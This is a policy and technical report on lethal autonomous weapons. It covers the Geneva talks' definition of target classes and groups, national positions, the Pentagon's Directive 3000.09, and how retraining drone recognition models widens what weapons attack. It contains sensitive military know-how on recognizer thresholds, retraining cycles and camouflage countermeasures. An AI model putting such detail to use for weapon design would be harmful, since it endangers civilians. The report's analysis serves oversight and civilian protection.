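Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A government could argue that its weapon is not autonomous because its officers selected the targets when they put only tanks on the allowed list.

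The December draft already rejected this argument by stating that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The final version of the paragraph also refers to a "specific group of targets", and some delegations asked what that meant. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on the last day that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

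Suppose a drone crew watches nine tanks stop in an orchard. The commander orders an attack on those nine, and several munitions divide the tanks among themselves. People have chosen this group of targets, although no one decided which munition would hit which tank. The next day the commander sends the same type of munition to search 40 square kilometers for tanks, without knowing whether there are any. The listed target class and the recognizer are the same on both days, but on the second day nobody has identified any of the tanks, and the weapon selects which one to attack.

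On the chair's reading, a class list can help a state comply with rules for autonomous weapons, but it cannot exempt a weapon from them. If a list were enough for an exemption, the rules would not cover the search of the 40 square kilometers, or a search for "any vehicle", which is also a class that people chose. The rules would then cover almost nothing, because every weapon with a recognizer has some set of classes.

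The line is less clear when targets move. If three other tanks replace three of the nine in the orchard before the munitions arrive, the recognizer will probably not detect the change. The munitions may then destroy tanks that nobody had identified. The chair did not explain how long a group still counts as the one the commander determined.

He stressed that the description depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose or main function. Read strictly, it would cover the munitions even on the day of the orchard, because they can also search for tanks on their own. It would also cover a Brimstone missile whose crew marks the target with a laser, because the missile can still search for armor. The group exception would then apply mainly to weapons that can attack only what a person has picked out, such as a drone that follows one marked vehicle. The chair asked delegations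 to read the sentences on classes and groups together, but he did not say how to apply them to a weapon with several modes.

Under the December draft, a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if its user uses it only to damage or destroy objects. This prevents a state from also excluding a weapon limited to radars on the grounds that it attacks equipment and so is not "lethal". The chair said that paragraph 25 and its subparagraph on effects belong together, and that any system with the described capability is included when somebody uses it. A Harpy would therefore presumably count even if it hit an unattended radar.

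The chair's explanation is not in the report's text, so its weight in later negotiations is uncertain. No delegation contested it when he invited comments. Only Türkiye spoke, and it said it would not address paragraph 25.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success. He points out that in a network, one device may detect an object, another may confirm it as a target and a third may attack it, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can contribute. This breadth has an advantage for target lists, because an army might keep the list and the recognizer on a computer at headquarters and send the drone only coordinates. A description that covered only the drone would then leave out the part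 of the system that determines what counts as a tank.

### Who may change the list during a mission

Negotiators call the settings within which a weapon operates its "mission parameters", which presumably include its list of allowed target types. The December draft called for states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own parameters without human intervention, including by learning during a mission. Under that draft, a drone that had found no tanks after an hour could not have added trucks to its list on its own.

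By September, the clause ruled out such changes unless a human carried them out or authorized them. Israel wanted to rule them out only where they would violate the laws of war, because lawful updates might happen within limits set in advance, with no one involved at the time. Under Israel's wording, the drone could have added trucks by itself as long as attacking them was lawful, so the list would have set no firm limit beyond existing law.

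Before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it understood the clause not to preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Under this reading, a commander could authorize tanks first and air-defense radars if there are no tanks, and let the weapon switch between them. The Harpy already works through a ranking of radars in this way. Türkiye's reading would not obviously allow a weapon to add a class that nobody had authorized.

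The words about self-protection could weaken a list considerably, though. Suppose a drone may attack only tanks, but its commander has authorized it to defend itself. If someone fires at it with a machine gun from the back of a pickup, the drone might destroy the pickup, which is not on the list. The attack would still be within parameters that a human had authorized. A rule on target classes would have to specify whether it also applies when the weapon defends itself.

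Türkiye added that the report created no new obligations, should not be a step toward a treaty, and should not require states to share source code or training data. Without that code and data, other countries would find it hard to check what a listed class means in practice.

States may have removed the clause on mission parameters before the night was over. A week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed topics that were absent from the adopted report, including limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters and the legal review of modified weapons. Either states deleted the clause after Türkiye had spoken, or they left so little of it that France no longer considered the topic covered.

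### Two more years of talks

The expert group could only recommend next steps. A Review Conference of the treaty's parties, which ended on November 21, 2026, had to decide on them. The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the 1980 treaty, but the conference did not promise that. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

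Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped the plan.

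The number of supporters depends on who counted and what they counted. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the treaty. By the end of the September session, the total was 76, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties, a majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. None of these figures measures support for limiting target classes, because a state can favor a treaty without favoring the ICRC's wording.

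Russia's position is the least open to a limit on types of target. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how humans control these weapons. Under this approach, Russia alone would decide which targets to list, within existing law. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians in war.

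Reuters reports that the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. However, the US delegation was more positive about the talks than Russia's. It praised the agreement on paragraph 25 and asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, so that experts could work out how existing law applies and when modified weapons need a new review. This work could produce detailed guidance on target classes, but the guidance would explain existing law rather than add a new prohibition, so cargo trucks could stay on the army's list.

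Austria wanted a treaty and warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama said that if the group was only going to repeat itself, five days of meetings would be enough. Switzerland also favored a binding instrument but was open to a combination of binding and political commitments. Under such a combination, states might make the ICRC's ban on targeting people binding and treat its restriction to certain objects as a political commitment.

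States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus system, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt the ICRC's wording in full. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Israel, which makes the Harpy, would be unlikely to join. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea and India also argued for keeping the talks in one place.

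### The Pentagon's directive

Until there is a treaty, which will be 2028 at the earliest, national policies decide what goes on a list. The best-known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not prohibit any class of target, so all four classes on the imaginary army's list, including soldiers, could in principle be approved.

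The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons much as the Geneva chair distinguished classes from groups. A weapon is semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This can include a missile that locks on to its target after launch, if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. Munitions fired at the nine tanks in the orchard could therefore count as semi-autonomous, while munitions sent to search 40 square kilometers for any tank would be autonomous.

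Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval unless they have a mode designed to work autonomously. A munition with a switch that lets it search for targets by itself would therefore normally need approval, even if an air force described it as operator-controlled.

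Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review, depending partly on their type of target. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment) as targets. A typical example is a Phalanx gun that shoots at incoming missiles. The 2023 version extends this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming. A supervised gun that selected people as targets would not qualify, even if it defended a base. A loitering munition that seeks out radars in enemy territory would not qualify either, because it is used to attack rather than defend.

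A weapon that attacks people therefore loses its exemption, but the directive does not forbid it. The ICRC would forbid the army to list soldiers, whereas the Pentagon would require senior officials to approve a weapon with soldiers on its list. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its intended targets differ substantially from those originally considered, or if there are substantial changes in its algorithms, its mission, its surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures. Adding cargo trucks to the target list of a munition approved for air-defense radars should therefore require another review, while adding one more model of air-defense radar probably would not. The department decides what counts as substantial in cases between these, and it does not have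 to tell other countries when it has changed a list.

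## How target lists change when recognition models are retrained

The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review when a weapon's intended targets or its algorithms change substantially. Reviewers can spot a new target class by comparing the old list with the new one. But retraining the recognition model can widen what a weapon attacks without changing the list. To notice that, reviewers would have to look through the training images or test the old and new models on the same vehicles.

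### One class, three kinds of drift

Suppose that at the start of the year an army's list of allowed targets has one entry, "armored vehicle", and its recognizer is trained to identify armored vehicles, trucks, vans and tractors. By summer, after retraining, its weapons also attack vans, trucks with steel plates, and one model of tractor.

The army deliberately added vans to its list of allowed targets because the enemy had begun using them to drive troops to the front. A commander approved the change, and a technician replaced a 0 with a 1 in the mask that encodes the list. This is an example of list drift, in which people add classes to the list over time. Adding a class leaves a record, and it requires no retraining if the recognition model can already identify the class.

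Label drift occurs when a class keeps its name but the training examples under that name change. For example, if enemy workshops weld steel plates onto trucks, the people who label training images may reasonably class the trucks as "armored vehicles," which makes them targets. After engineers train the next version of the model on these images, a bank's armored cash van will resemble the training examples much more closely than before, even though the wording of the target list has not changed.

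Boundary drift occurs when retraining changes which objects a recognizer accepts, even though the target list and labeling rules stay the same. In one example, a weapon attacks objects that its recognizer scores above 0.9 for "armored vehicle". The recognizer gave one model of tractor a score of 0.86, so the weapon flew past it. After engineers retrained the recognizer on more winter footage, the score rose to 0.92, and the weapon now attacks tractors of that model, although nobody decided that it should.

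Editing the target list, relabeling the training data and retraining the model can each narrow what a weapon attacks as well as widen it. An army can remove vans it had added to the list, labelers can move plated trucks out of the armored vehicle class into their own, and a new version of the model may reject a tractor that the previous version accepted as a target.

Adding a class to a target list can require retraining that changes how the recognizer identifies other classes. If the recognizer had never learned to identify vans, engineers would have to train it to do so before a commander could list them, and that retraining could also shift the boundary between tanks and tractors. New examples can also affect how the recognizer classifies objects that resemble them. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warns that an algorithm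 trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. Adding "military bus" to a list therefore requires checking how the recognizer classifies every other kind of bus.

### How often developers retrain

Developers and officials speak of constant updates to the recognition models used in the war in Ukraine, but they rarely give an interval. People who follow the war often say that developers retrain the models every few weeks, which is plausible but rests on very little evidence.

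The most detailed account is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that engineers "frequently retrain" recognizers on new footage to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but does not say how often. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to new Russian camouflage but declined to give details. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers also retrain their models continuously.

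Two other sources describe fast progress in Ukraine but do not state how often drones receive a new recognizer. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, writes that Ukraine's algorithms can learn "in near-real time". *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, from the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says that a technology can go from an idea to a real-world test within weeks and that the defense ministry adds new training data daily. People still have to label new footage, train a network, test the result and install it, so a ministry could add data every day but release a new version only twice a year.

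The only figure in days for updating a recognition model is for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors that listens for drones and cruise missiles. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train a model, and then updates all the sensors remotely. A model that recognizes vehicles could probably be retrained about as quickly, since the networks on small drones are small and quick to train. But drones in storage are harder to update than fixed sensors with a permanent connection. A unit might therefore fly drones from March and June on the same day, with the same target list but different recognition models.

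A three-week interval is therefore a reasonable assumption for working out the effects of frequent retraining, but nobody has established that it is normal.

### From combat video to training images

Ukraine has enough footage to retrain recognition models often. The unit behind the defense ministry's Avengers software began in 2022 as volunteers who labeled video from fixed cameras along main roads. It now runs Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their own models. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, puts the country's collection at 5 million labeled battlefield frames. Most come from DELTA, the military's digital map and command system, and the ministry keeps adding more. The labeled targets include tanks, artillery, air-defense systems, infantry and drones.

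In March 2026 the ministry said it would also open its data to allies. Britain's government was the first foreign government to gain access to the platform, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Up to a dozen British companies are to use it. To protect soldiers who are still fighting, the ministry removes identifying details and delays releasing the data, so these companies will train on somewhat older footage than the ministry has.

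Companies submit their training code to the platform, which runs it and returns a trained model, as a ministry official explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. They cannot take the images away. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which holds images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026) describes a commercial supplier that offers labeled Ukrainian drone video to authorized users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries, with vehicle classification among its categories.

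When many companies train on a shared collection, label drift can affect all of them at once. The Avengers team did not have enough people to label everything, so volunteers and private companies helped, and the team wrote common rules to keep the labels consistent. If those rules start to count armor-plated trucks as armored vehicles, every company that trains on the collection will adopt the change in its next version, perhaps without noticing. Companies that train on other data may define "armored vehicle" differently. The Ukrainian company ZIR System, for example, told CSIS that it had trained its target-recognition software on open-source data.

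Recognizers can also pass their mistakes on to later models. The Avengers team built models to help its analysts label millions of frames. Suppose such a model proposes 100,000 labels, 1 percent of them wrong, and the analysts catch nine out of ten errors. The next recognizer is then trained on 100 wrong labels. These will do little harm if they are scattered at random, but if most of them are tractors labeled as armored vehicles, they could change what the recognizer classifies as an armored vehicle.

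### What pushes lists wider

Russian forces have replaced some of their armored vehicles with motorcycles, cars and vans. The extent of this change is hard to measure because Ukraine's general staff counts cars, trucks and fuel tankers together in its daily claims of Russian losses.

A short target list is less useful to an attacker when soldiers travel in ordinary vans. Suppose a district contains 2 armored vehicles, 40 vans that carry soldiers and 300 civilian vans. A flawless recognizer limited to armored vehicles would find 2 targets. If a commander adds "van" to the list, the same recognizer would accept 342 vehicles, almost nine in ten of them civilian. Attacks on the civilian vans would not count as false engagements, because the recognizer would have correctly identified each one as a member of a listed class.

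Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply lines in 2026 show why an army might accept a wider list. RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones, among them the American-made Hornet, have hit trucks up to 200 kilometers behind the front, including on roads civilians also use. A weapons expert at Janes, quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), says developers trained the Hornet's software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones toward a rough target area and have the software direct them onto military targets they find there.

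Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike, although the description above sounds like autonomous engagement. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator select an object, which the software may have flagged, and then attacks it. If so, having "truck" on the drone's list affects only what it proposes as a target, though the list would determine what it attacks if Ukraine ever removed the operator's approval.

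Products already recognize many kinds of light vehicle. CSIS says ZIR System's software can identify targets including infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans and trucks, as well as tanks and artillery. A Ukrainian serviceman quoted in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* describes an onboard model trained on cars, trucks and motorcycles. Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* reports that the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision updated its software, which had recognized mainly heavy equipment, to recognize more than 30 types of object. That software analyzes images and does not steer weapons.

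A recognition model may identify more classes than the weapon is allowed to attack, because it also has to recognize civilian vehicles in order to reject them. However, once the model can identify minivans, only a setting prevents the weapon from attacking them. The companies do not publish those settings.

The defense ministry's measure of success could also favor wider recognition. The ministry says that Avengers detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in video streams, but it gives no figure for the civilian vehicles that the software marks by mistake. A team judged on the detection rate has a strong incentive to detect the remaining 30 percent. Some of that equipment is under nets or behind trees, where it looks less like the clear examples and is easier to confuse with other things.

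Ukraine also gives its drone units points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on new equipment. According to press reports in 2025, units earned about 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for killing a soldier in the spring, and the award for killing a soldier had risen to 12 by autumn. The points influence which targets human crews choose, so they are only indirect evidence about target lists for autonomous weapons. But they show which targets the military wants hit more often, and companies that sell software to these crews have a commercial reason to make it recognize those targets.

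### The same average with different errors

Suppose two versions of a recognition model are tested on the same 10,000 civilian vehicles, and each misclassifies 100 of them as armored. Both have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so they would look equally safe in a report that gave only this rate. But only 60 of the misclassified vehicles are the same for both versions. The update corrects 40 of the old errors and introduces 40 new ones, making the weapon dangerous to people in vehicles that the old version did not mistake for armored ones.

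Researchers call such a case a negative flip, meaning that the old version was right about an object and the new one is wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of objects tested. It follows that

*new error rate = old error rate – positive flip rate + negative flip rate*.

In the example, the new version's error rate is 1.0 – 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0 percent. A lower error rate can also hide flips. If the new version corrects 60 of the old errors and makes 30 new ones, its error rate falls to 0.7 percent. Its makers can truthfully announce 30 percent fewer false alarms, although the new version mistakes 30 vehicles for targets that the old version did not.

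The average is even more misleading if the new errors fall on one kind of vehicle. Suppose all 40 involve one model of tractor, and the test set contained 50 of these tractors. The new version then accepts 80 percent of them. In a farming district with 20 such tractors, the expected number of false alarms in a full search, *λ*, rises by 16. Under the earlier search model, a munition with that *λ* would attack the real target in about 6 percent of flights and a tractor in nearly all the others. In a district without those tractors, the update might make no difference or might be an improvement.

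Flips also add up over a year. A new version every three weeks means about 17 versions a year, with 16 changes between them. If each change brings in 40 vehicles that no earlier version accepted, 740 of the 10,000 will have been potential targets at some point, though never more than 100 at a time. A farmer therefore cannot assume that a tractor rejected by every version so far will be rejected by the next.

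### Why retraining moves the boundary

A network uses the same settings to score tanks, trucks and tractors, so a change that improves one score can shift the others. The change is most likely to cause misclassification when a vehicle has a small margin, which is the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for any other. For example, a tractor with raw scores of 2.1 for "tractor" and 1.9 for "armored vehicle" has a margin of 0.2, and a slight change in the settings can cause the network to classify it as an armored vehicle.

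*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips, in which a retrained model misclassifies something the old model classified correctly, are most likely when developers add new classes, because this tends to reduce the margins of the old ones. Training a weapon's model to recognize motorcycles could therefore change what the weapon does with tractors, even if nobody adds motorcycles to the list of allowed targets. The paper proposes a training method that preserves the old classes' margins.

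According to the same work, an update can also, in extreme cases, change the label of objects that the old version classified with high confidence, for example because the new version relies on a misleading association. If most new training pictures of plated trucks show them on muddy field tracks, the network may learn to associate mud with armor. Shaya found that a network could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, which shows how easily this can happen.

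An update can change which objects a model recognizes even without new training data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a network with a different design, trained on the same data, can make fewer errors overall and still misclassify objects that the old network got right. An update can also make a network easier to fool. For example, the new version might fail to recognize a tank with a printed pattern that did not fool the old version, although both recognize the tank without the pattern.

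A recognition model can lose some of what it learned when developers add new data. The quickest method is to train the last version further on new images alone. This adjusts the network to reduce errors on those images but does not protect what it learned from the old ones. Engineers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. For example, if a recognizer learned in August to reject combine harvesters and developers then trained it over the winter only on snow-covered tanks and trucks, it might accept harvesters as targets again the following summer.

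As a precaution, developers usually train the model on the old and new images together. This reduces forgetting but does not prevent negative flips, where the new version misclassifies an image that the old one classified correctly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines this method. Developers start again from a general-purpose network and train it on the combined data. The new version is more accurate on average than the old one, but its negative flip rate is high.

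In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy on a few classes fell by more than half when only the other classes had training images from the new angle. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a class can lose when it is left out of new training data. He compared separately trained networks instead of updating one, so the tests did not measure forgetting.

The research on flips uses general classification tasks, and no armed force appears to have published a flip rate for a weapon. An overall rate would also need adapting, because it does not separate out the flips that endanger civilians, which are those that move an unlisted object into a listed class. If a new version calls a truck a bus when the old version labeled it correctly, for example, that counts as a negative flip but makes no difference to a weapon limited to armored vehicles.

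### Seventeen releases a year

Under the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 trials without an error show with 95 percent confidence that a recognizer wrongly accepts fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. A recognizer whose true error rate is just over that limit still has about a 5 percent chance of completing all 3,000 trials without an error, and this chance matters more when testers have to repeat the test.

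A release every three weeks means about 17 tests a year. If every candidate were just over the limit, the chance that at least one got through would be

*1 – 0.95^17 ≈ 0.58*,

or 58 percent. An army that released one version a year would face a risk of 5 percent.

This is close to the worst case. Most candidates from a competent team may be well under the limit, and the test reliably rejects versions far over it. A recognizer with three times the permitted error rate would pass only about once in 8,000 attempts. The danger comes from versions slightly over the limit, which a team may well produce if it keeps pushing for more detections until a version fails the test.

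Ukrainian practice could multiply the number of tests. CSIS reports that developers get better results from several small recognizers, each trained for a particular drone or camera, than from one large one. With five recognizers, there would be 85 releases to test instead of 17. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one bad version passes rises to about 99 percent.

Stricter tests can reduce the risk, but they require many trials and reject many good versions. To keep the yearly risk for one recognizer at 5 percent, each test could wrongly pass only 0.3 percent of borderline candidates. That takes about 5,800 trials without an error per release, or almost 100,000 a year. Even a recognizer that wrongly accepts only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would fail about 44 percent of the time by making at least one mistake in 5,800 trials. A unit waiting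 for software that can recognize targets under the latest camouflage would be unlikely to tolerate such rejections.

Testers can run recorded footage through each new version instead of making 5,800 new flights every three weeks. But old footage does not show vehicles that have only just appeared on the roads. It also loses its value as a test if engineers train the next version to avoid the errors it revealed, since a recognizer can then pass by learning that particular footage.

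The Avengers team tests its models on a set of images that does not overlap with its training data. CSIS gives the example of a tank in different colors, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. Such pictures show whether a new version misses disguised tanks. The set would also need many pictures of tractors to show whether the new version has started mistaking them for tanks.

### What happens without retraining

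An army could avoid label drift and boundary drift by never changing the recognizer, but the recognizer's performance would still change as the vehicles in front of it changed. For example, the Avengers team's first models worked on video from roadside cameras, and they became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine in 2022. Drone footage showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions.

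In 2026 Russian crews began painting trucks with black and white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that people easily see through this disguise, but a recognition model would need to be retrained on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the paint, and a truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared. Painting a truck takes far less work than collecting and labeling thousands of images, so a defender can force an attacker either to retrain often or to accept worse recognition.

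Tests support the military case for updates. In the TNO camouflage study, retraining recovered a little under half of the average precision that the network had lost on camouflaged vehicles. CSIS says regular updates also reduce the risk of misidentification as the enemy's tactics change.

Whether retraining protects civilians depends on which vehicles have changed and which pictures are added. When an enemy paints or covers its vehicles, an old recognizer mostly misses them, so the attacker loses targets but civilians are in no more danger than before. The risk to civilians grows when their own vehicles change. If medics and volunteers near the front fit anti-drone cages to their vans, and the recognizer's training pictures show such cages only on military vehicles, it may begin to accept the vans as targets. Retraining on pictures of caged civilian vans could correct this, but adding more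 pictures of caged tanks could make it worse.

Even if the recognition model is frozen, the confidence threshold for identifying a target can still change. A commander whose drones keep flying past striped trucks and covered tanks can lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. A tractor that scored 0.86 would then count as a target, even though nobody had retrained the model or changed the list.

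## Whether a list can stay fixed while the recognizer changes

An army that retrains its recognizer every three weeks does not need to change its area limits. Suppose orders confine a drone to a rectangle of open country, 10 kilometers by 4. The drone compares its position with the corners of the rectangle without using the recognizer, so retraining does not affect the comparison, although jamming can falsify the drone's satellite position. After a strike, anyone who finds the crater can check on a map whether it lies inside the rectangle.

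A limit to armored vehicles is different, because the drone has only its recognizer to tell it what class an object belongs to. Boulanin and colleagues and the Geneva drafts group limits on target type with limits on time and space, but these limits do not hold equally well when the software changes. If *L* is the list, *t* the threshold and *s_v* the score from version *v* of the recognizer, the drone may attack any object in the set

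*A_v = {x : s_v(x, c) ≥ t for at least one class c in L}*.

An army can fix the list of target classes and the confidence threshold, but the set of objects the weapon will attack still changes with the recognizer. Reviewers can't detect this change from the drone's log, because the entries come from the same recognizer. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, the log will contain "armored vehicle, 0.93", as it would for a real tank. To find the error, a person has to look at the stored image or the wreck.

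Locking the list therefore fixes the words, and the army needs some other means of fixing which objects the words cover.

### Signing the list

A digital signature can protect the list from tampering. The office that approves the list signs the file with a secret key, and the drone carries a matching public key that can verify the signature but not create one. If anyone has altered a single character, the check fails and the drone does not arm. This prevents unapproved list drift, such as a technician at the front adding "van" by changing a 0 to a 1. The approving office can still make that change, but its signature leaves a record.

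The office can also sign the threshold and the recognizer, so that a commander could not quietly lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 and nobody could install an unapproved version. A recognizer, however, is a file of perhaps millions of numbers, most of which change with each retraining. The signature proves that somebody approved the file, but neither checking it nor reading the numbers would show which tractors the new version accepts.

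### A rule that retraining does not touch

The drone could also apply a simple rule about size or heat, separate from the recognizer, and attack only if a target passes both. Under the earlier invented rule for sensor-fuzed munitions, a target must be warm, metallic, 1.5 to 3.5 meters high and 5 to 9 meters long. A 12-meter bus would fail this rule however often engineers retrain the recognizer, and even if somebody adds "bus" to the list, provided the sensor measures its length correctly. The rule therefore sets an outer limit on all three kinds of drift, but it would not exclude a 7-meter delivery truck with a warm engine.

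A rule about emissions is much stricter. If a munition with a camera may attack only objects that are also transmitting like an air-defense radar, no change to its camera software can make it attack a parked bus. But the rule works only for radars that are switched on.

The enemy will also give the army reasons to loosen such rules. A "turtle tank" under its metal shell may be more than 3.5 meters high, so the army will want to raise the height limit. This kind of change is at least easy to see, because a reviewer who learns that the limit has risen from 3.5 to 4.2 meters can look up which trucks and harvesters now fit within it.

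### Requiring a frozen recognizer to agree

An army could keep one recognizer frozen, with its own locked list, and let the drone attack only objects that both the frozen and the current recognizer accept. Nothing that the frozen recognizer rejects could then become a target, even if engineers changed the labels, the training images or the current list. In the earlier example, two versions each wrongly accepted 100 of 10,000 civilian vehicles, and 60 of those vehicles were the same. If the drone kept the older version as a check, it could attack only those 60, because each version rejects the 40 other vehicles that the other accepts.

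The benefit depends on how often the two recognizers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 1 percent of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, of those vehicles. If the frozen recognizer also accepts half of the vehicles that the current one wrongly accepts, both will accept 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. In the district with 980 civilian vehicles, one recognizer would wrongly accept about 10, an independent pair about 0.1 and the pair with shared errors about 5. A planner who assumed independence when half the errors were shared would underestimate the number of wrongly accepted vehicles by a factor of 50.

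For two recognizers with the same false-alarm rate *f*, and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the general formula is

*rate for the pair = f² + ρ·f(1 – f)*.

A correlation of 0.1 raises the rate from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent. If half the errors are shared, the correlation is about 0.49.

A single kind of vehicle can cause this much overlap. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles are combine harvesters, and both recognizers always accept them because neither had harvesters in its training images. Each also wrongly accepts about 0.5 percent of the other vehicles, at random. Requiring the frozen recognizer to agree removes nearly all the random errors but none of the errors on harvesters, so the pair still accepts about 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles. A third recognizer trained on similar images would not screen out the harvesters either.

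The overlap was smaller in Jacques's example of two search munitions, where a lookalike that fooled the first had a 14.5 percent chance of fooling the second, instead of 10 percent. Those figures came from assumed error rates, not measurements. Errors probably overlap more when recognizers share training images, such as those of companies that use the Avengers collection. The best frozen check would use a different sensor and be trained on different images, labeled by different people.

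The military objection is that a frozen recognizer misses targets hidden by the disguises that made retraining necessary. If the current version detects 80 percent of tanks under a new kind of net and the frozen one detects 50 percent, the pair can detect at most 50 percent. Units would soon ask for a newer frozen version. An army might replace it once a year after a long test, which would limit the chances for drift to one a year instead of 16.

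### Refusing unfamiliar objects

An open-set recognizer rejects objects unlike its training examples, so it can protect a harvester that was missing from them. But it is a weak defense against drift in what counts as a listed target, because each retraining also changes what counts as familiar. Once labelers count trucks with added armor plate as armored vehicles, the recognizer may accept a bank's cash van as familiar. Engineers could freeze the examples that define "familiar", but the drone would then also reject newly disguised tanks.

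### Vehicles that every release must spare

Testers could check each new version of the recognizer against a fixed set of pictures of civilian and protected vehicles, such as tractors, buses, cash vans, ambulances and the white personnel carriers of UN peacekeepers. People outside the development team would decide the correct labels for these pictures. If engineers relabeled armor-plated trucks in the training images and the next version accepted a cash van as a target, that version would fail the test. It would also fail if the training labels stayed the same but a shift in the recognizer's decision boundary made it accept the van.

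Requiring a perfect result would block almost every release. With 50 types of vehicle and 300 independent pictures of each, a good recognizer that wrongly accepts one picture in 1,000 would still make about 15 mistakes. Testers could instead allow up to two mistakes per type. That recognizer would then fail on at least one type about one time in six, a rate developers could probably tolerate. A version that had begun to accept 8 percent of harvesters would make about 24 mistakes on them and practically never pass. But one that accepted 1 percent of harvesters would still pass the harvester test 42 percent of the time.

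If the test collection includes an armored ambulance built on the same carrier as a listed target, any recognizer that reliably accepts the carrier will fail the test. The army then has to take carriers off the list or ambulances out of the test. This is useful because someone has to make that choice in writing before the weapon encounters an ambulance.

As with any test on recorded images, testers have to keep the pictures secret from the developers and add new ones as new vehicles appear on the roads.

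| Remedy | List drift | Label drift | Boundary drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list | Stops unapproved changes | No effect | No effect |
| Separate size, heat or emission rule | Sets an outer limit | Sets an outer limit | Sets an outer limit |
| Frozen recognizer with its own locked list | Blocks new classes | Blocks newly accepted objects | Blocks newly accepted objects |
| Refusal of unfamiliar objects | No effect | Little effect after retraining | Helps with objects absent from training |
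| Fixed test collection | Detects it if testers rerun the test after each list change | Detects it for vehicles in the collection | Detects it for vehicles in the collection |

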